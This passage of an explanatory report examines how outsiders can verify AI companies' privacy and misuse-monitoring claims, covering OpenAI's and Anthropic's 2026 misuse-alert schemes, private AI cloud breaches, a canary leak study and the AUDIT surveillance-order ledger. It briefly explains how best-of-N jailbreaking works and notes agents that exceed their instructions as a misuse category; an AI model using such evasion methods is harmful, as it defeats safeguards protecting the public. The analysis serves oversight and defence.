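With Clio, outsiders rely mostly on Anthropic's word. Anyone can download the clusters from the 2026 pilot, and the Imperial College researchers looked for private information in them. But nobody outside the company can confirm that the sample was random, that Anthropic ran the published method, or that the counts are right. Anthropic's staff also reviewed every cluster before release and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study, mainly those describing how users got around the company's safeguards. Anthropic told the researchers each time and gave a reason, but the researchers could not see what was missing.

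Urania comes with a mathematical proof, so outsiders can check the method without trusting Google. But the proof doesn't show whether a company has run that method on its own data with the stated ε, so with Urania alone, outsiders still have to trust the company on that point.

Google's Recorder system allows the most outside verification. Its privacy-critical code is open source with reproducible builds, so outsiders can match it to the entries in the public log. They can then confirm, without Google's cooperation, which programs can decrypt the uploads and how much noise those programs add. They still have to trust the chip maker and assume that nobody has broken the enclave.

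But the system proves only that the statistics are private, and an overseer also needs to know that they are accurate. The access policy leaves out the question given to the language model, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the question is and analysts often want to change the wording. If a company used the same design for chatbot conversations, it could tell the model to classify propaganda requests as "creative writing", and every public check would still pass. Adding a hash of the question to the policy would fix the wording in advance, and an overseer could require the company to show it the text.

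Fake data is harder to prevent. Cheu and colleagues say that their key service does not stop an operator from adding invented uploads. Differential privacy would still protect real users, but the totals would be wrong. A company could dilute an embarrassing category with thousands of harmless fake conversations, or never upload the conversations of its most important customers.

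## Misuse alerts without staff access: the OpenAI and Anthropic schemes

A misuse alert has to identify an individual account, which private statistics hide. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that searches business customers' requests for misuse and raises alerts without the AI company's staff reading the requests. Both systems followed a dispute over whether Anthropic could keep its customers' data.

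### The 30-day rule

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the AI company keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for two new models. Claude Mythos 5 was open only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5 was a generally available version of the same model with extra safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, even when customers used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Ordinary consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

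Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will work, yet any single attempt may look like a clumsy question. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread over many sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves using a company's stolen login details are hard to spot without a record of how that company normally behaves.

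Under the rule, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system had flagged something, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it had flagged the content or was legally required to keep it.

Many customers still objected, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports. Anthropic concedes that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own clients and rewrite contracts. Some companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. These objections are mostly to outsiders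 holding or reading the data. The same companies had long monitored their own staff for insider threats and wanted help extending this monitoring to AI agents.

On 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering zero retention. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, but had probably started work on it well before OpenAI's preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large US banks had spent months on the design with Anthropic.

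### Where the data goes

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, with customer storage | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored content | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's own storage | In the customer's own cloud account, if it opts in |
| Encryption keys | Customer's own keys optional | Customer's own keys available | Customer's own keys optional |
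| AI company staff who can read it | A few approved reviewers | None, except for suspected child abuse images | None needed, if the customer opts for fully automated review |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Appeal | Not described | The customer can appeal and choose what to share | Not described |

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's setup instructions for its system. A safety classifier checks each incoming request. If the classifier refers a request for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records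 are, but no copies of them. If the customer has turned on its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record.

Automated software then looks for patterns across the related records. When it finds one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer investigates using the information in its own systems. A customer that thinks the alert is mistaken can send OpenAI any material it believes will help.

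So "zero retention" here still involves a 30-day record, but the customer, not OpenAI, keeps it. Some record is hard to avoid because, as Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In Gogia's summary of the dispute, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the AI company to hold the alert.

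In another version, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the encrypted records on its own servers and excludes the content from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception implies that somebody could decrypt the records if a court demanded it, perhaps by getting the key from the customer.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic. It looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. It sends any flag straight to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond. Anthropic does not charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing and reading the data.

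The two companies seem to store different amounts. Anthropic describes a window of traffic, while OpenAI's system, according to Convective, keeps only requests that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects. Keeping less is better for privacy but could miss the attacks that justify the system. Suppose an attacker splits a plan into ten requests so harmless that no classifier refers any of them. If the system sampled one request in twenty, the chance that it kept at least two of the ten to compare would be about 9%. OpenAI's sampling rate may be higher, and its classifiers may well refer borderline requests.

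Either system could also miss an attacker who works slowly enough for the early records to expire. Attackers who steal logins from several companies are another problem, because each company then holds part of the evidence under its own keys.

### Hidden from staff, readable by software

OpenAI and Anthropic promise that their employees won't read the content, but the promise doesn't cover their software. The software has to read it, because the model needs a readable prompt to answer and the detection software needs readable records to find a pattern.

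An employee who can change that software could therefore change what it outputs. It normally outputs very little, but even a short answer can be sensitive, as with Rowstron's auditor. An alert for "biological weapons, high severity" on a drug company's account might hint at an unannounced research programme. If someone at the AI company added a category for "merger plans", the alerts would reveal inside information even if no employee opened a prompt.

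A customer who wanted more than a promise could ask for an attestation that the detection software ran in an enclave and released only the agreed signal. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither enclaves nor attestation, though the company is clearly interested in both. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, attestation and similar tools can support strong safety checks without routine human access, and give stronger guarantees than a policy can. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, security incidents and software updates.

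Updates are a particular problem for misuse detection because attackers adapt. The company has to change its classifiers often, and customers would have to check a new hash each time. Publishing the classifiers would also let attackers practise against them, as Jin and colleagues warned about open-source safety filters. The company could instead keep the classifier secret and pass its output through a small public program that allows only a category and a severity, much as Rowstron's auditor does. Customers could then check that program once instead of inspecting every classifier update. They would still have to trust the company to assign the categories honestly, because the classifier would be secret.

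Even a perfect attestation of the detection software would cover only the stored records. The customer also relies on the AI company to delete the readable prompt after the model answers it, and cannot check from outside that it does.

### Who sets the rules

The AI companies write the detection rules. Anthropic says that customers "control how data gets reviewed", which refers to what happens after a flag. In an endorsement in the same announcement, one customer says it keeps custody of the data "while Anthropic operates the detection". Neither company's announcement gives customers a veto over new categories or promises to publish changes.

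The companies have also kept the power to change the arrangement. Anthropic decides which models fall under its retention rule. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for specific models, with advance written notice. It can then move that customer to Private Retention or, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", to Safety Retention, under which its staff may read content that the classifiers have flagged.

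This makes OpenAI's promise conditional, but without it OpenAI could never see more than a category and a severity, and a dangerous customer could answer every alert with a plausible explanation. The notice requirement means that a customer who is misusing the model will know when to stop. But it also prevents OpenAI from secretly starting to read a customer's prompts, which matters more to the great majority of customers.

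Of the five properties introduced at the start, both schemes do a lot for input privacy, at least against the AI company's staff, and the short alerts help with output privacy. Flow governance is uneven because the customer can control the storage and the keys, but the AI company controls what questions are asked of the data and can withdraw its service from anyone who refuses. No outside party has a say in any of this.

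### How far the schemes have got

OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to Convective. By November, OpenAI listed both versions in its developer documentation, though customers still need its approval and must set up their own storage for the zero-retention version. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the scheme does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

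Anthropic's scheme is at an earlier stage. The company's help page *Covered Models*, which includes models designated on 9 November, still lists 30-day retention as the default and says that Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases, beginning in autumn 2026. Companies can apply through a form, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing it does not guarantee access.

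In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and its two successors with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can change or end this exception at any time, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic, but it has given up the stored data that it called necessary in June. Perhaps it judged that a well-known bank was unlikely to plan a cyberattack and could monitor its own staff for a few months. It may also have feared losing the bank's business. Either way, the exception shows that large customers had considerable bargaining power.

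The two schemes appear to have had little outside scrutiny. In August, The Next Web noted that the technical details of OpenAI's system were not yet public. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to one. Experts can use a white paper to look for flaws in the design, but not to confirm that the running system matches the company's description. Neither company's announcement mentions an independent test. OpenAI's outside assessors may eventually provide one, because their remit, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes safeguards and monitoring systems.

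The banks and other companies that advised Anthropic examined its design, but they had a stronger reason to check who could read their data than to check whether the alerts catch misuse. A customer is harmed if the system leaks its secrets, but may never find out if the system misses an attack on somebody else. Independent testers would need to plant realistic misuse in a customer's traffic, spread it over several weeks and accounts, and count how much the software found.

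### What large customers were willing to accept

The dispute is useful evidence on whether powerful organisations will accept checks on their use of AI. They resisted a rule that let an outside company store their prompts and, in some cases, read them, but then helped design a check in which software reads much the same material for much the same purpose. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers, and that its conversations included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, said this took hundreds of hours, according to PYMNTS.

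The check also stayed compulsory in substance, because customers under the new policy still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, The Stack reported. So they objected less to monitoring than to losing custody of the data. An overseer who wants access to a powerful institution's records might have more success asking to run an agreed program where the records are stored than asking for a copy.

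However, agreement was easier here than it would be in an audit. Customers benefited from the monitoring, which can warn them about stolen logins and rogue employees, and they keep control of most of what follows an alert. A bank that welcomes a private warning about a junior trader might object to a system that reported its chief executive to a regulator. Anthropic also chose which companies' endorsements to quote in its announcement, so customers who disliked the new scheme would not appear there.

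### When the customer's leaders are responsible

How well an alert works depends on who misused the account. If a thief stole an employee's login, the company is the victim and the right recipient. If an employee used the model to build malware, the company will usually want to stop it. But if the chief executive told the security team to use the model to break into a rival's network, Anthropic's software might correctly detect this and send the alert to that same team, or to a colleague who reports to the chief executive, and nobody outside the company would have to be told.

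OpenAI's design does somewhat better here because OpenAI, as a second party, would see an alert for, say, serious cyber misuse and could suspend the account. The company could then appeal, claim that it had permission to test the rival's defences, and hand over only the records that fit this story. OpenAI could insist on seeing the rest, and close the account if the company refused. Doing so would stop the company from using OpenAI's model, but it would not reveal to the rival, a court or the shareholders what had happened.

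Misuse is a more serious risk when the customer is a government. A minister who used a model to profile journalists critical of the government might not trigger any alert, since the misuse that both companies describe is mostly cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and agents that exceed their instructions. If there were an alert, the ministry would receive it. If the AI company also received it, the company would have to decide whether to confront a government that could be one of its largest customers and might also regulate it.

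One advantage of these schemes over most of the techniques described so far is that the audited party doesn't write the records. Every request passes through the AI company's servers, so a customer can't withhold one from the classifier. OpenAI's index should also reveal if a stored record later disappears, and it would reveal alterations too if it included a hash of each record. An outside body checking a ministry's use of a commercial model could also receive the alerts. A parliamentary committee, for example, could receive the category and severity at the same time as the ministry and have the power to demand the underlying records.

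Such a committee would still miss anything the ministry ran on its own copy of an open model, or through another provider without the same arrangement. It would also learn nothing about how the AI company's own executives use unreleased models internally, because both schemes check only what customers do.

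## Private AI clouds and the security failures of November 2026

Customers of the OpenAI and Anthropic alert schemes have to trust that the software reading their prompts does only what the company says. A private AI cloud tries to replace some of that trust with evidence. It runs the model inside secure enclaves (trusted execution environments, or TEEs), so the company hosting the model cannot read the prompts, and it lets outsiders check which software the enclaves run. Apple, Google and Meta offer such services to consumers, and smaller companies sell them to developers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing one too.

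Before sending a prompt, the user's device checks the server's attestation against an approved list of hashes, then encrypts the prompt so that only the server's enclave can decrypt it. The prompt may travel through a gateway, such as a reseller, which forwards it but cannot read it. Inside the enclave, a program called a proxy decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model server, the software that runs the model. The enclave then sends back the encrypted answer and deletes the conversation.

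The approved list is a public log that the company can add to but not edit. Each new version of the software gets an entry containing its hash. A single short hash of the whole log depends on every entry, so deleting an old entry would change it. Such logs usually arrange their hashes in a tree, so a phone can confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular one by computing about twenty hashes. Outsiders can also keep copies of the log and compare them to check whether the company is showing a targeted user a different log from everyone else.

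Suppose a company wanted to copy an opposition party's prompts. It could install server software with a back door on Monday and remove it on Tuesday. In an ordinary data centre, nobody outside the company would have any record of this. In a private AI cloud, users' devices would connect to the new version only if its hash was in the log, and the hash would stay there after the software was removed. An auditor could still use it a year later to investigate what ran on that Monday.

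### What outsiders can inspect in four designs

How much that auditor could learn depends on what the company published besides the hash. A hash alone shows only that something changed. With the program file, experts can take the software apart and study it, but this is slow. With the source code and a reproducible build, they can read the code and confirm that it is what ran.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests from iPhones. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that compares several private AI clouds and proposes an open one, Apple publishes the software its servers run but only part of the source code, so outsiders can confirm what is running but cannot rebuild it. Apple pays researchers who find flaws, and Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one that earned a researcher $150,000. But Apple also designs the chips and runs the authority that certifies them,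 so users have only Apple's word that the hardware is genuine.

Google's Private AI Compute serves Gemini models to users of its Pixel phones, among others. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google publishes the hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic, and that an outside security firm reviewed the design. The ordinary processors use AMD's enclaves, while the AI chips use Google's own protected platform, which Google considers comparable. Google's internal services check the servers' attestations. At launch in November 2025, outside experts could not yet inspect these attestations, but Google promised to allow this in a later release. It also promised to pay for reports of flaws.

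Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out principles for designing such a service but does not describe one in use. It treats the customer's ability to verify the program that handles the data and trace where the data goes as optional, though an overseer would probably want this feature most. Without it, the customer has to trust both the model's owner and the cloud provider. The paper is stricter about theft of the model's weights. For the most dangerous models, it repeats a RAND report's advice that enclaves include protection against physical attacks.

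OpenPcc runs on hardware that anyone can buy. Intel and NVIDIA certify the chips, and a different party runs the service. The prototype served Llama-3 8B, a small open model, and increased the GPU computing time for each request by less than 10%.

| Design | Status | What outsiders can inspect | Can they rebuild it? | Who certifies the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In service | Program files and some source code | No | Apple |
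| Google's Private AI Compute | In service | Hashes and a summary of an outside audit | No | AMD and Google |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper | Principles only | The paper | Nothing to rebuild | Depends on the cloud provider |
| OpenPcc | Prototype | Program files and source code | Yes | Intel and NVIDIA |

*OpenPcc* gives its own design full marks on all seven criteria, but the paper also chose those criteria, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Its summary table credits Google with separating the operator from whoever certifies the hardware, but the text, more plausibly, faults Google for combining the two. Still, the paper seems right in its main finding that neither of the large services in the comparison lets an outsider trace the full path from source code to running machine.

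### The canary study

In November 2026 the security company Dragos published a test of how well AI providers protect their customers' prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports on two million prompts that contained "canaries", which were fake login details and web links. Each canary appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have seen that prompt or a copy.

Between July and November, the canaries exposed three breached providers, the earliest in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Some of the stolen prompts carried a zero-retention flag, but Moore wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

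Other leaks happened without an intruder. One Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later admitted that its security monitoring had collected links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed, and had found no sign that prompts or answers reached third parties.

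Canaries could be useful to overseers because planting them requires neither the provider's permission nor access to its records. A used canary is strong evidence of a leak, but an unused one proves little, since a thief might copy a prompt and never try the password in it.

OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards customers' requests to many AI providers, reacted within days. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection to one model), some as a precaution. OpenRouter is also adapting the canary test to run continually. It had not named the three providers by 1 December, but Miller says they appear to be Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Phala sells only private AI inference, so its customers were paying for protection against this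 kind of theft.

### What failed at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

The breached Phala server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, which switched off the enclave's protection. Miller argues that a properly used enclave should have stopped the theft. The intruder also had to get into Phala systems that the enclave was never supposed to protect. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases of customers' traffic passing through software left in bypass mode. In June, Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) had disclosed a separate flaw in a management interface, which let an attacker modify some customers' protected machines.

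OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, but sent none after 11 November. Phala has since published a preliminary incident report and a detailed one.

In early November an intruder took control of one of NEAR AI's servers by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, the open-source model server running inside the company's enclave. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded the account details of about 100 users, and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents that ran outside any enclave. NEAR AI repaired all its servers, replaced its credentials, informed the affected users and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. It also conceded that confidential computing "does not protect against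 a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

The attestation for that server could have been perfectly valid throughout, because the expected program was itself the problem.

Miller describes a reported flaw at Venice, but no theft. Venice is a reseller that passes encrypted prompts to providers such as Phala and advertises end-to-end encryption, meaning that nobody in between can read the conversation. But the information that determines who can decrypt the answer passes through Venice's own servers outside this encryption. A researcher who goes by KTibow pointed out that a Venice insider, or someone who had broken into those servers, could therefore arrange to read the answers. The enclave could not prevent this, because the instructions it received would appear to come from the customer.

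None of these cases required anyone to break the chip's protections, so an auditor should ask more than whether an AI service "uses an enclave". The auditor should also ask which requests actually go through the enclave, who has examined the software inside it, and what the operator can still change from outside.

### How well the outside checks worked

The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had come close to catching the NEAR AI flaw. It has published a review of every version of NEAR AI's software since July, dozens in all. In August it noted that some of the model server's controls required no password, and in September it added that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those controls and the outside world. But it missed both of the other weaknesses that the intruder used, as it acknowledged in an account quoted by Miller.

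NEAR AI had still not set the password in November, so the published warnings had no effect. A reviewer with no contract cannot make the company respond. If a regulator had received the same reviews, it could have demanded a fix within a week, without finding the other two weaknesses.

Four volunteer reviews of the relevant code between March and November missed the Venice flaw. Miller reports that one of them was his own. Juraj Bednar did two of the others, so the four were not fully independent. If they had been independent and each had had an even chance of finding the flaw, all four would have missed it only about 6% of the time. Each review's true chance was probably well below half. An overseer should therefore take little comfort when several reviewers find nothing wrong with a system.

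Miller knows of only one professional review of the smaller providers' software. It covers dstack, which NEAR AI and Phala use to set up their enclaves. Two consultants examined parts of the code between 26 May and 13 June 2025 (zkSecurity, *Audit of dstack*, 2025). That was more than a year before the November failures, and the model servers that run on top of dstack are separate software. Miller also found no private inference provider with a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that covers this software, so reporting a flaw of the kind covered by Apple's $150,000 bounty would earn nothing at a smaller provider.

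Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in the system Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp, including eight that might have let an attacker bypass its privacy guarantees. In one case, the system loaded some of its settings after the chip had hashed the software, so a malicious employee could have used those settings to change what the system did without changing the attestation. Trail of Bits also describes how Meta fixed the problems. If a company with Meta's resources had eight such serious flaws, smaller companies with almost no professional review probably have some that nobody has found.

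Frequent updates make the code harder to review. NEAR AI released dozens of versions in about four months, and reviewing one version gives little assurance about the next. A public log accurately records every version even if nobody has read the code.

### When the audited party owns the data centre

The November failures were in software and in how people ran it, which companies can fix. Physical access is a more lasting problem. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke the guarantees of several makers' enclaves. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that others did so again in September 2026. Intel and AMD leave it to whoever owns the building to prevent such attacks.

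Customers therefore need to know whose building their workloads run in, and attestation does not show this. After the 2025 attacks, Phala (2025) told its customers they needed to take no action, but acknowledged that "attestation alone doesn't prove where your confidential workloads actually run".

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a user could verify a genuine enclave and still send data to a different, compromised machine. Meta's system for WhatsApp was among those affected. The usual defence is to tie the attestation to the encrypted connection, as the double-blind evaluations did. Sardar's team tested seven ways of doing this, and none fully prevented the problem.

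Cloud companies could help by vouching for each machine's location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Google Cloud's attestations for Intel and AMD enclaves contained no real endorsement from Google as operator. The Proof of Cloud project tries to fill this gap by having outside witnesses confirm where a machine is.

But proof of location does not help if the audited party owns the building, as Google or a ministry with its own data centre would. Apple and Google each certify some of their own hardware, so they could in principle certify a machine that lacked the protections instead of tampering with one that had them.

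An overseer should therefore treat an attestation from such a party as a statement by that party that would be hard to fake. For stronger evidence, the overseer would need control over the physical machine, for example by having it run in a building neither side owns or having inspectors seal it and return unannounced.

### What a public log can and cannot catch

In defence of open private AI clouds, some of these failures came to light because the systems were open, and outsiders would probably not have seen the same faults in a closed service. KTibow could examine Venice's encryption because enough of the design was public, and reported the flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it. NEAR AI's software and settings were also public, so Miller and teemoon could work out afterwards what had gone wrong without relying on the company's account.

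The canary study doesn't show that private AI clouds are less secure than ordinary ones. Providers that rely on enclaves handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day, yet one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped, Phala, uses enclaves. Miller therefore calls such providers overrepresented, but one case is far too few to compare failure rates.

This defence works well for Venice but only partly for NEAR AI, because public code helps an attacker as much as a reviewer. For months, anyone who looked could see that the password was missing. The defence works least well for Phala, because Dragos caught that leak with canaries, which work just as well on a service that publishes nothing. A log of approved software also cannot show that a request went through a server with its protection switched off, unless the user's device refuses to send a prompt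 without a valid attestation.

In a consumer service, the device belongs to the person whose privacy is at stake, who has good reason to insist that it connect only to logged servers. An audit of powerful people lacks this safeguard. If the users are a minister's staff, the ministry configures their laptops and can connect them to any server, including one that appears in no log.

Private AI clouds also create a new problem for overseers because they are designed to leave no usage records. Google's version discards each conversation when the session ends, and Google says its administrators cannot read the data even in an emergency. If officials used such a service to profile journalists, an overseer could learn from the log which software had answered them, but neither Google nor a court could recover what they had asked.

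Designers could work around this by putting a recorder inside the enclave. It would encrypt each request and answer so that reading them required two keys, one held by the institution and one by a court. If the institution later removed the recorder, the software's hash would change and the new hash would appear in the public log. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already keeps some encrypted records with the customer, though without a court or a public log. Ordinary users would have good reason to reject such a recorder, so it would make more sense in a separate service for officials, whose employer can require them to use it.

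## Checks on state secrets: surveillance orders and nuclear warheads

A recorder that a court could help unlock would require a government to accept a check on its own secrets. Researchers have already designed such checks for police surveillance orders and nuclear warheads. Prototypes of both worked, but no government appears to have put them to use.

### Sealed surveillance orders

When US investigators want someone's emails, they often need a judge to order the email company to hand them over. The judge may seal the order, which hides it from the public, and forbid the company to tell its customer, so that a suspect doesn't change their behaviour. Seals should be temporary, but judges often forget to lift them.

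In *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (2012), Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such orders, considered them a bigger secret than the cases of the FISA court. That court meets in private to approve intelligence surveillance and handled nearly a thousand cases a year. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. People who don't know about an order can't appeal against it, and companies usually find it cheaper to comply.

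Smith proposed a public cover sheet for every order, listing details such as the kind of data sought, the suspected crime and how long the order would stay sealed. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea into a cryptographic system called AUDIT. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the paper's co-authors, helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s.

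### One order from issue to unsealing

Suppose an agency suspects an email account's owner of fraud and wants the account's messages from January to March. A judge approves the request and seals the order for six months.

The judge's computer posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger that nobody can edit. The judge must also post the date the seal expires, and can add Smith's cover sheet. The random number used to make the commitment goes into the sealed order, because the agency will need it for its own proof.

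The agency sends its request to the email company. It also posts a commitment to the request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the account in the request is the one the judge approved. This proof identifies a particular order, which could reveal which judge approved the surveillance and when. If that reveals too much, the agency can prove only that the account matches the one in any of, say, the last 1,000 orders.

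Before releasing any data, the company checks the judge's digital signature and looks for the agency's commitment on the ledger. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A digital signature would be much harder to forge. After releasing the data, the company anonymously posts a commitment to it, with a proof that the order covered all of it.

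Six months later, anyone reading the ledger can see that the seal has expired and ask for the order. If the judge releases the order and the random number, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the original entry. The judge can still refuse, but the public now knows that the order exists.

The public can also ask the agency to prove that a request complied with some other rule. If the agency refuses, a judge decides whether the refusal was justified, and the public sees the decision. The agency therefore does not have the veto that PySyft gives each side.

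### Counting the orders

The public would also like to know the total number of orders the courts issue, but courts may not want to show their figures to other courts' staff. Secure multi-party computation can add up the figures without revealing any court's own, as it did for the three AI companies in the earlier example. But if each of about 900 federal judges sent a piece of their figure to every other judge, they would exchange over 800,000 messages, and the count could stall if one judge went offline.

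Frankle and colleagues use the twelve regional appeals courts instead. Each judge splits a figure into twelve pieces, sends one to each court and can then disconnect. That takes 10,800 messages. The table shows a smaller version, with three judges, three appeals courts and arithmetic that wraps around at 100.

| | Piece for court 1 | Piece for court 2 | Piece for court 3 | True number of orders |
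|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 52 | 90 | 72 | 14 |
| Judge B | 31 | 8 | 64 | 3 |
| Judge C | 77 | 45 | 86 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 43 | 22 | 25 |

Judge A's pieces add up to 214, which counts as 14. Each appeals court adds up its own column, and the three column totals come to 125, which counts as 25. If courts 1 and 2 shared their pieces with each other, they would know that two of Judge A's pieces were 52 and 90. But the third piece could be anything from 0 to 99, so Judge A's figure could be too. The figures stay secret as long as one appeals court keeps its pieces to itself.

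The total can still reveal an individual judge's figure. Judges B and C could subtract their combined figures from 25 and learn that Judge A issued 14 orders. With hundreds of judges, this would require an implausibly large conspiracy, although a count for a very rare crime might still point to one court.

AUDIT can also compute results such as the number of courts that issued more than ten orders for Google's data (one, in this example). This is harder because the appeals courts have to compare each court's figure with ten without reassembling the figure from its pieces, which takes several rounds of messages.

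In tests, adding up figures from 300 judges took nearly eight minutes when every judge took part equally in the computation. When twelve appeals courts did the computation instead, adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Questions of the "more than ten" type took tens of minutes for a few hundred judges, which is still fast enough for statistics that courts publish once or twice a year. However, Frankle and colleagues simulated all the courts on one computer with invented figures, and did not count the time judges would need to submit their data.

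Each zero-knowledge proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce and was only 287 bytes long. Checking one took a few milliseconds, or about a third of a second if the agency hid its order among 1,000 others. These proofs take far less computation than proofs about language models because they only show that two hidden pieces of text are the same.

The prototype did little more than match text. Frankle and colleagues did not build the proof that a company released only the messages an order covered, which would have to handle dates and the contents of a mailbox. The longest text they tested was 1,232 bytes, or roughly 200 words, which is enough for an account name but probably too short for a full order.

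### Orders that never reach the ledger

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot force anyone to record what they do. AUDIT relies partly on agencies and companies watching each other. If an agency posts one request and sends the company a different one, the company can see the mismatch and tell the judge. If the company releases too much data or posts nothing, the agency can report it. Each has some reason to report the other, because staying silent could make it look like an accomplice.

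But if the agency and the company work together, they can leave the ledger empty or fill it with consistent lies. Frankle and colleagues propose that when the data becomes evidence in a trial, the judge should check that the right entries exist. This would not help against surveillance that was never meant for a trial, such as a police chief's attempt to find out which officials are talking to a reporter. AUDIT also relies on the courts to record every order.

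The ledger therefore can't guarantee that every request is recorded, but it makes cheating harder because two institutions must cooperate to hide a request. An executive who misuses their own company's AI model may not need outside help to hide it.

### What the courts did instead

In 2018 the team was exploring whether it could build a working prototype with federal judges, according to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*. Smith hoped that court administrators would then adopt it. No court is known to have done so, and the project's page at MIT, *AUDIT* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018), lists the paper but no deployment.

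Some courts have become more open by simpler means. In 2019 the federal court in Seattle agreed to list several kinds of surveillance requests and report on them every six months (Mackey, *Victory*, 2019). The federal court in Washington, D.C., issued a standing order on how to unseal such records only after a journalist and his lawyers spent nine years on the case, according to *Federal court issues win for public access* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press).

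The judiciary also publishes annual statistics on wiretaps, which intercept communications as they happen. The latest report, U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), shows that authorised wiretaps fell by 24% in a year. SC Media's *U.S. judiciary to publicly disclose use of hacking tools in wiretaps* (2026) reports that from 2029 the statistics will include how often judges approve hacking tools for wiretaps, but not how often they approve them for copying data already stored on a device.

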